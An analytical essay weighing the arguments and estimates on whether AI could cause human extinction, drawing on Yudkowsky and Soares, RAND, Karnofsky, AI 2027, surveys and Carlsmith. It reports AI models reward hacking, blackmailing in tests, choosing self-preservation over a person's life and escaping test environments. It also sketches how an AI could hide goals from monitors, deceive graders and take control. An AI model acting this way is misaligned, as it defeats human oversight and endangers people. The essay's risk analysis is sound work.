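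Alexander has the stronger case on this point, but it bears mainly on premise 1, since a general factor of ability is no evidence of what a machine will try to do. According to Robbins's satirical summary, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders didn't intend. Pinker answered him in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), beginning with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which a superintelligence seems aligned until it sees people as an obstacle. That scenario is far-fetched if engineers can tell what goals they have given a machine, but much less so if they can't.

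### What training puts into a machine

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers can neither choose an AI's goals nor tell what they are. A modern AI is trained rather than programmed with goals. A training program tries the model on examples, scores the results and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the model would have scored better. This process, called gradient descent, selects for behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. In their example, an AI that has learned to paint a barn red does not necessarily care about red barns. It might care about its owner's approval, or about something people have no word for, and still paint the barn equally well. Its motive would make a visible difference only later, when it had options that it never had in training.

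Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but nobody could easily have predicted beforehand that people would enjoy ice cream. They conclude that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Because such an AI would be more powerful than people, they expect it to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

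Training does go wrong in these ways on a small scale. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game but was rewarded for collecting points. It steered in circles collecting points without winning. Researchers call this reward misspecification, because the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Goals can go wrong even when the reward is right. Another system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and to pick up shields because they helped. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept picking up shields, though they were no longer useful. This is goal misgeneralization, where a goal that worked in training leads to the wrong behaviour somewhere new.

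A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thinks ordinary training will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he gives a 70 per cent chance that training on human feedback will be enough, and a 70 per cent chance that better methods will succeed if it isn't, which leaves a 9 per cent chance that both fail. Max Harms, who works on alignment at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, answers that training on human approval teaches a machine to say what people like to hear. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, he writes, it would have learned to argue for slavery. He also cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began flattering users because it was trained on human approval.

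Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly, so it is more like a brain learning than a species evolving. What people learn is fairly predictable. Someone raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

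This seriously weakens the evolution analogy, but it is less comforting than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Their example and Harms's are the same case, since the child and the slaveholders' AI both absorb what their teachers approve of. If Barnett and colleagues are right, companies will get roughly what they train for. That differs from what they want whenever the people rating a model prefer flattery or an automatic test gives full marks for cheating.

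Carlsmith (2025) makes a different objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, arguing that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter, just as an accountant can keep honest books for very strange reasons. To show that strange motives lead to disaster, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that those motives would affect what the AI does in a situation where it could do irreversible harm. They think that gaining superhuman power would be such a situation, because no training could have covered it.

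### Parables and evidence

Barnett and colleagues also complain that the book uses parables in place of evidence. Its chapter on misalignment contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company that trains an AI called Mink, but almost no empirical research. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the dispute, since they run an AI company and critics tell them its work will destroy the world. But their request for evidence is reasonable, because the book's theory is about the results of existing training methods.

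The closest thing to such evidence they found is a list in the book's online appendix. It includes a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, models that chose to let a person die in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves, and a version of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares take these cases as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human, and that such behaviour is rare. One reader of their essay answered that a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, because people also have preferences that others do not share. That seems right, so pessimists can argue that superhuman AI would be dangerous without claiming that its mind would be alien.

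The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is more serious. Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour as evidence for their theory, but they give little weight to friendly behaviour because companies have repeatedly trained models to seem friendly. If bad behaviour supports the theory, its absence must count against the theory at least somewhat, a rule Yudkowsky himself explained in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). For example, if the theory gave a 60 per cent chance of blackmail in tests and its rival gave 30 per cent, someone who started out undecided should become 67 per cent confident in the theory on seeing blackmail, but drop to 36 per cent on seeing none. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a chatbot's assurances about its own friendliness count for very little, but years of mostly good conduct in situations that nobody trained for should count for more.

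Harms defends the book as a short introduction for the general public, which makes simple arguments and spends many words on intuitions because these help uninformed readers most. He thinks a non-expert who comes away from the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is making a mistake. Their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions without finding any. Other defenders say some dangerous behaviour will not appear until AI is much more capable. That may be true, but it means the case for near certainty rests on theory.

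Bentham's Bulldog conceded to Harms that earlier models had been less nice than they seemed, because they "weren't agentic" and so had few chances to do harm. Current models work as agents, so researchers can see what they do when they have those chances.

### Evidence from current models

Yudkowsky and Soares's list also includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing it properly. The example supports the claim that training can instil behaviour the designers did not intend. It is weaker evidence that nobody can predict the result, because one would expect a system to learn to cheat wherever cheating earns the full reward.

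Barnett and colleagues accept that reward hacking and flattery are concerning. They count these among the most plausible future risks from AI because existing systems already show them. But they see a huge difference between such faults and a high probability that AI will kill everyone.

There is also encouraging evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If this carried over to larger models, progress that makes AI more dangerous would also speed up the work of making it safe. But the agents had a great advantage because someone had already identified each failure and found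 a way to measure it.

AI agents have also left their test environments and broken into other systems. *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (Page, 2026) takes this as a sign that misalignment is already a real problem.

### From current models to a superintelligence

The cheating and the escapes are good evidence that AI may not do what people want, which is all that premise 2 requires. They are much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would turn against humanity. Cheating on a task is far less extreme, and what a superintelligence would do depends on whether people correct these faults before AI becomes too powerful to correct.

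Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive difficulty is the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it could kill everyone if it tried. They conclude that alignment methods have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not easily take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which people can observe and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow progress to raising unfriendly dragons, which will kill their owners once fully grown, however long that takes.

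The dragon analogy is poor because it assumes that the dragons stay unfriendly, and whether people can change that is the point in dispute. But Barnett and colleagues' argument requires the middle stage to last long enough for people to learn from it, which is doubtful if AI improves as fast as the more explosive growth models allow. It also requires the faults to be visible. A company can train away cheating that it detects, but the same training might teach a model to cheat in ways the company does not detect, and the measured rate of cheating would fall in both cases.

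If training gave a model the overriding goal of getting its grader's approval, the model would behave well as long as people did the grading and could see what it had done. If it became able to deceive the graders or take control of the grading, the same goal would give it a reason to do so. Earlier tests would not have revealed this, because passing them would have been a weaker model's best way to get approval.

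## Whether AI could kill everyone

Premise 3 is that AI beyond human ability would have the means to kill everyone or to disempower them permanently. Killing everyone is much harder than disempowering them. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts mostly worry that people will turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Either could be a disaster without killing everyone. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that most discussions of extinction are vague and don't explain step by step how AI would come to threaten humanity. Chin maps such steps for six dangers, but he counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, and four million is only one person in 2,000.

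### RAND's three routes

The American research institute RAND made a more direct attempt to fill this gap. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction, and they asked only whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They doubted that it could because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

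They looked first at nuclear war. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, or AI might deceive officials with false data or take control of weapons without permission. But even if AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they expected some people to survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

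They could not rule out extinction by disease. They think a deliberately designed disease could probably be nearly 100 per cent lethal. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

The third route is to change the climate deliberately. If AI only sped up ordinary global warming, people could still live somewhere, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A smaller mass of them than the plastic people produce each year could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report also says it is unclear what AI would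 contribute. A determined government might manage it too, so the clearest way to kill everyone is weak evidence that AI in particular is a threat.

Vermeer and his colleagues conclude that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause extinction:

- It has extinction as its objective.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide what it is doing.
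- It can keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. At present the last condition is the hardest to meet. People run the power stations, data centres and chip factories, so an AI that killed most of them would soon shut down while some people were still alive. An AI pursuing its own goals would have to wait until machines could do this work.

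The report's first condition, that extinction is not plausible unless somebody intends it, seems too strict. It is probably true of the report's three routes, because each requires long and careful effort. But an AI that controlled enough industry might cause extinction without intending to, by pursuing a goal that conflicted with people's survival, as in Bostrom's example of the calculating device.

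### The arithmetic of survival

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Each additional nine after the decimal point would divide the number of survivors by ten. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of eight billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
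| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

These figures assume that the disease reaches everyone. If it reaches only a share r of the population, and kills a share f of the people it reaches, then

survivors = 8 billion × [(1 − r) + r × (1 − f)]

A disease that killed everyone it reached, but reached only 99.9 per cent of people, would leave eight million alive. That is ten times as many as would survive a disease that reached everyone and killed 99.99 per cent. Beyond a certain point, isolated communities matter more to human survival than how deadly the disease is.

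The arithmetic understates the danger in some ways. If the 800,000 survivors were spread evenly, a city of a million people would have about 100 and most villages would have none. They would have to find one another and grow food before they could rebuild anything. The RAND report also points out that such a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, and that a capable attacker might combine several methods.

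A second blow that killed 99.99 per cent of the 800,000 survivors of the first would leave 80 people. It would probably kill a smaller share, because those survivors would tend to be the hardest people to reach. To kill everyone, an attacker would have to search for the remaining groups while civilization collapsed. A terrorist group that used AI to make a weapon would struggle to do this, because its own members would be dying and its computers would be losing power. Misuse of AI by people is therefore more likely to end in a global catastrophe than in extinction.

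### Whether an accident could grow into extinction

An accident involves no attacker who would look for survivors, but its effects can spread widely. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a failure in one service can disrupt others that depend on it. Suppose an AI managing a region's electricity makes a serious mistake. Telephone networks lose power, so repair crews cannot coordinate and the blackout lasts longer. Deliveries of food and medicine then stop. Backup systems may not help if they rely on the same software or communications as the systems that failed.

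Each of these steps might not happen. A neighbouring grid may supply power, another company may deliver the food, or engineers may run the equipment by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki cite research in which failures cascade through models of interdependent networks, but stress that this does not establish a path to extinction.

Turning off the AI may not be enough to stop the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an off switch works well for a known program on a known machine. It works less well if other copies are running elsewhere, or if people have already acted on the program's output. A hospital or power company might also be unable to operate without the system, so its managers would hesitate to turn it off. Independent backups therefore make an off switch more useful, because people can use it without losing essential services.

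Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of coming through it:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment after a catastrophe. For illustration, if the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe were 20 per cent and Q were 95 per cent, the first term would be 1 per cent. The second term covers outcomes that don't require a catastrophe, such as the slow loss of human influence that Moon has since modelled with his colleague Benjamin Boudreaux. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes this work.

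If an AI caused a blackout by accident, the chance that some people would survive is probably high. A blackout long enough to threaten human survival would also stop the AI that caused it, and many subsistence farmers need little from the grid. The chance of survival would be much lower if an AI with its own power supply attacked, because it could keep attacking.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND had overlooked how people usually seize power, which rarely requires killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control could kill people later, by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also saw no reason for a superintelligence to limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of.

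This reply addresses whether AI could take control, and does not refute RAND's finding that it would be very hard to kill everyone in a world that was still resisting. The change of question is fair because an AI in control would already meet most of RAND's conditions. It would control the physical systems, people would obey it, and it could take as long as it liked to build machines that could replace them. Survivors' ability to hide and rebuild, which is important in RAND's analysis, would give them little protection if the AI could keep looking for them for centuries.

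But the example of Rotterdam makes taking control look too easy. German troops were already in the Netherlands, and five years later armies from abroad drove them out. An AI could keep control permanently only if it had the equivalent of an occupying army and no outside power could defeat it.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI would not even have to be superintelligent to win. He imagines AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes vastly more computing power than running a single copy. His estimates are 10^30 operations to train it and 10^14 operations per second to run it, so the computing power used for training could run copies for

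10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The company that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is around 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more computers until there were billions of them. The argument doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If each copy cost ten times as much to run, the company would still start with 30 million, a larger workforce than any company has.

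Karnofsky doubts that people could stop the AIs by unplugging their servers. He expects that the AIs would behave well while their numbers grew, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks until they have a chance of winning. Meanwhile, the AIs could recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them. They could also make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. He doesn't think a balance of power between companies would help either, because AIs belonging to different owners might unite against people.

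Karnofsky assumes from the start that the AIs would be united, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that cooperate to overthrow them. Millions of copies of one model might well share a goal, but models from rival companies could have different goals and might report one another. Being numerous also would not give AIs control of factories or weapons. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish intelligence from resources, authority and coordination, and 300 million brilliant remote workers would begin with only intelligence. Karnofsky answers that businesses and armies will hand over much of the rest because doing so is profitable or useful. This is believable, since companies already give AI agents access to their systems. But it would take time, and people could still refuse to connect the most dangerous equipment.

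Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". His argument therefore gives more direct support to the claim that AI could disempower humanity than to the claim that it would cause extinction.

### The "race" ending of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors tried to describe the whole course of events in *AI 2027* (2025). They held about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In the "race" ending everyone dies, which takes seven main steps:

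1. AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.
2. It acquires goals in training that its makers did not intend, and conceals them.
3. Researchers find warning signs, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI because a Chinese rival is two months behind.
4. Officials come to rely on the AI's advice and give it more authority.
5. The AI directs the construction of a robot economy that no longer needs people.
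6. The American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain and merge into a single system with no rival.
7. In 2030 that system kills most people with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

The first step has the best support so far. In the scenario, AI triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by January 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that algorithms account for about half of all AI progress, so this would double the overall pace, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. Getting from there to superintelligence within a year is much less certain. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the improvement they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

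The second step has partial support. Current models do cheat, but the scenario requires an AI to hide a lasting goal from researchers and from the other AIs that monitor it. Hiding the goal is easier in the scenario because the AI has switched from reasoning in words to reasoning in long strings of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that if the AI still reasoned mostly in honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the scenario would be more optimistic.

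The next two steps involve human decisions and require no extraordinary technology. The AI wins officials over by giving excellent advice and trading favours. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the scenario would still work if the AI were no better at this than a typical lobbyist. That seems plausible for an AI that people already trust, although almost every important institution would also have to make the same mistake.

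The robot economy is among the weakest steps, at least on this timetable, which has the AI's factories producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues point to the conversion of industry in the Second World War, and to modern car factories, which produce their own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't produce another car factory, or the mines, power stations and chip plants it depends on. RAND has warned that a software update may one day be enough to put millions of existing robots under a hostile AI's control. Those robots would still have to be able to keep industry going.

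In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, writes that a misaligned AI could attack people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If building the necessary robots took twenty years instead of two, people would have much longer to discover the AI's goals, but the danger would remain if they never did.

The bargain between the American and Chinese AIs is even more speculative. Both would have to be misaligned, and they would have to build a successor that both could trust to pursue their goals. If they failed, one of them might gain by exposing the other, which would give people a powerful ally.

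In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions the scenario's final attack. He argues that if the defenders also have powerful AI, the killing is "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. This is a strong objection, since by 2029 the scenario's doctors can already cure most diseases. Kokotajlo replied, in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, that in this ending people never work out how to make AI loyal to them. He is right about his own story, in which the AI that should protect people belongs to the attacker. But the attack's success then depends heavily on the earlier steps. If even one large country kept an AI it could trust, some of its people might well survive.

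The motive for the killing is also weak. The AI kills people for the land they live on, yet it scans its victims' brains for storage and later breeds human-like creatures to admire its work. An AI willing to take that much trouble could presumably leave people an island. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, about two and a half years before the attack. The existential catastrophe, the loss of that control, therefore comes well before the extinction. By 2030 the AI has the means to kill everyone, and people's survival depends on whether it has any reason to spare them.

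## How likely experts and forecasters think extinction is

In autumn 2026, several people who build AI publicly estimated the chance that AI would kill everyone. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to well over 50%. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the typical estimate among forecasters with excellent track records was below 0.5%.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Explaining his decision on X, he wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects his posts and the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.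 The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate.

Some of the warnings were about outcomes other than extinction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability for literal extinction, but he thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Paul Christiano, who co-authored an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By November he thought AI might take over within six to twelve months and wanted a pause (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*). People could survive a takeover, so neither of Christiano's statements is an estimate of extinction.

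Later in September, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonials from current and former AI researchers. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Irving gave no time limit and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

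Coxon insisted that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. He had no obvious gain from resigning, and Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. But sincere people can still be wrong. Hubinger's job gives him unusual knowledge of how alignment fails in current models, which bears on premise 2, but no special knowledge of whether isolated communities would survive an attack or how governments would respond.

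Other prominent people's estimates vary much more widely. Axios lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk at around 20 per cent and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome. LeCun declines to give a number but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### Surveys of AI researchers

People who speak out about extinction are unlikely to be typical of their profession. In October 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16 per cent.

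A different group of respondents estimated the probability that the same thing would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. One person could not consistently give both answers, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. If adding a detail can double the typical answer, many respondents probably had no settled estimate before Grace and her colleagues asked for one.

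In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects to the way the survey framed its questions. Another problem is that only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people Grace and her colleagues invited took part. About half of those who answered gave 5 per cent or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent, depending on how the people who ignored the invitation would have answered. It is probably nowhere near either extreme, because the survey covered many subjects and few people would have taken part just to give their views on extinction.

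A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats were not their main worry, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with Grace's result, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

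The London team surveyed its respondents in summer 2024. Four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29 per cent were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems. The two questions differ, since a person can oppose the fastest possible development and still be content with the present pace, though opposition may also have grown between the surveys. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent might want a slowdown, and so might someone who worries only about jobs, so support for one doesn't show how likely a person thinks extinction is.

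*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) extends Grace's question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The 10 per cent in the title is poor independent evidence because language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of commentary on Grace's survey and on AI risk.

### What the public thinks

When the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts this with another finding from the same poll, that 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

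Reports of polling after Coxon's resignation give higher figures. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the share with that fear as 63 per cent, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds see a moderate risk. Fear may have grown over the year, but the wording may also account for some of the difference, because it is easier to agree that AI "could" end humanity than that it is likely to.

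The polls are clearer about what people want. In October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed was about right and 8 per cent wanted it faster (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that the public wants to slow AI development without stopping it. These results are little evidence of whether extinction will happen, but they matter for premise 4 because elected governments have some reason to do what most voters want.

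### The forecasting tournament and what happened next

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well at predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Their discussions did little to narrow the gap.

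Individual answers varied much more than the medians. Seven people gave exactly zero, and the middle 90 per cent of the remaining answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

Nobody can yet score these forecasts, but the participants also predicted AI progress, and both groups underestimated it. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard that year.

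Later forecasts have been no more accurate. The institute began another survey on 20 April 2026, when the best AI could do software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 per cent reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median predictions of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters for the end of the year. By September, the benchmark trends that Naam criticizes implied nearly 27 hours. Naam doubts that such figures describe real work, but the forecasters were predicting the benchmark. This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

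These mistakes are about speed, so they directly affect only premise 1. How much they should change a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk depends on how much that forecaster's optimism relied on slow progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought a global catastrophe caused by AI, one that killed a tenth of humanity, was five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. If progress was rapid, they attributed about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI. The philosopher Toby Ord also ranks AI above other dangers.

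If the same ratio holds for extinction, a superforecaster who was certain of slow progress and is now certain of rapid progress should raise her estimate from 0.38 to 1.9 per cent. Her estimate would still be lower than that of the experts of 2022 and far lower than Hubinger's. The forecasters in the institute's study agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

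### Why the figures are hard to compare

The estimates differ in what they predict and by when.

| Source of the estimate | Probability | Outcome | Time limit given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 70% | extinction | three years, without regulation or a slowdown |
| Irving | about 50% | extinction | none |
| Amodei | 10–25% | catastrophic outcome | none |
| Hubinger | above 10% | extinction | ten years |
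| Nanda | at least 10% | extinction | none |
| AI researchers in 2023 (median) | 5% | extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | none |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | 3% | extinction | 2100 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | extinction | 2100 |

A missing time limit can change the meaning of a figure completely. If a total risk P were spread evenly over T years, the risk in each year would be

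annual risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Hubinger's 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. Irving's 50 per cent would be nearly 7 per cent a year if it covered a decade but only 0.7 per cent a year if it covered a century, in which case he would be less worried about the coming year than Hubinger is. The real risk would probably be concentrated around the time when someone first built superintelligence. That makes it more important for an estimate to include a date, because the risk over the next ten years depends heavily on whether superintelligence arrives in that time.

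Williams's figure also assumes no regulation or slowdown. Someone who accepted it, but saw an even chance of regulation or a slowdown that would cut the risk to 10 per cent, would put the overall risk at 40 per cent.

People also mean different things by "p(doom)", the shorthand for their probability of disaster. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. A person who gave an AI takeover a 20 per cent chance, and thought the AI would then kill everyone in half of those cases, could honestly answer 20 per cent or 10 per cent, depending on whether the question was about takeover or extinction.

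Expert opinion also depends on who chooses to work on AI. People who expect it to become very powerful have more reason to make it their career, and people who fear it are drawn to safety research, so Hubinger's field would contain many worried people even if the risk were small. Other biases work in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Researchers who find the risk intolerable may leave, as Coxon did, and those who stay usually own shares whose value depends on the work continuing.

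The hardest problem with these estimates is that there are no past cases to check them against. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days she gave a 10 per cent chance of rain. No one has such a record for AI extinction, because no superintelligence has ever existed. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026, which Axios cites, describes today's systems as incapable of causing a loss of control, so every estimate concerns machines nobody has yet been able to study. Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20 per cent, says that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

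### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith tried to improve on a gut feeling by dividing the question into six steps and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had come true. His original 2021 estimates covered the period up to 2070.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
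| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This continues until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

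Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest changes are enough to do this. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps gives 12 per cent, while subtracting ten points from each gives less than 2 per cent. Reviewers who used their own figures disagreed much more. Soares's estimate was above 77 per cent, and Thorstad's was about one in five million.

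Yudkowsky thinks that chains like this tend to give answers that are too low, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone might think that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of six steps is 90 per cent likely if it is hard and 30 per cent likely if it is easy. Each step then averages 60 per cent, and multiplying six of those gives less than 5 per cent. But the chance of all six steps is 53 per cent if alignment is hard and almost zero if it is easy, so the right answer is about 27 per cent. The simple multiplication gives too low a figure because each step that comes true is evidence that alignment is hard. Few people adjust for this in their heads by raising the estimate for each later step, to 75 per cent for the second and 84 per cent for the third.

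A chain can just as easily give an answer that is too high. People hesitate to call a step very unlikely when someone has described it in plausible detail, as the difference between Grace's two questions suggests. A person who gives each of six steps at least a 40 per cent chance will get an overall probability of at least 0.4 per cent, however far-fetched the story is. Leaving out a step has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100 per cent. If a disaster also required rival AIs to cooperate, and that had a one-in-five chance, a chain without this step would overstate the risk fivefold.

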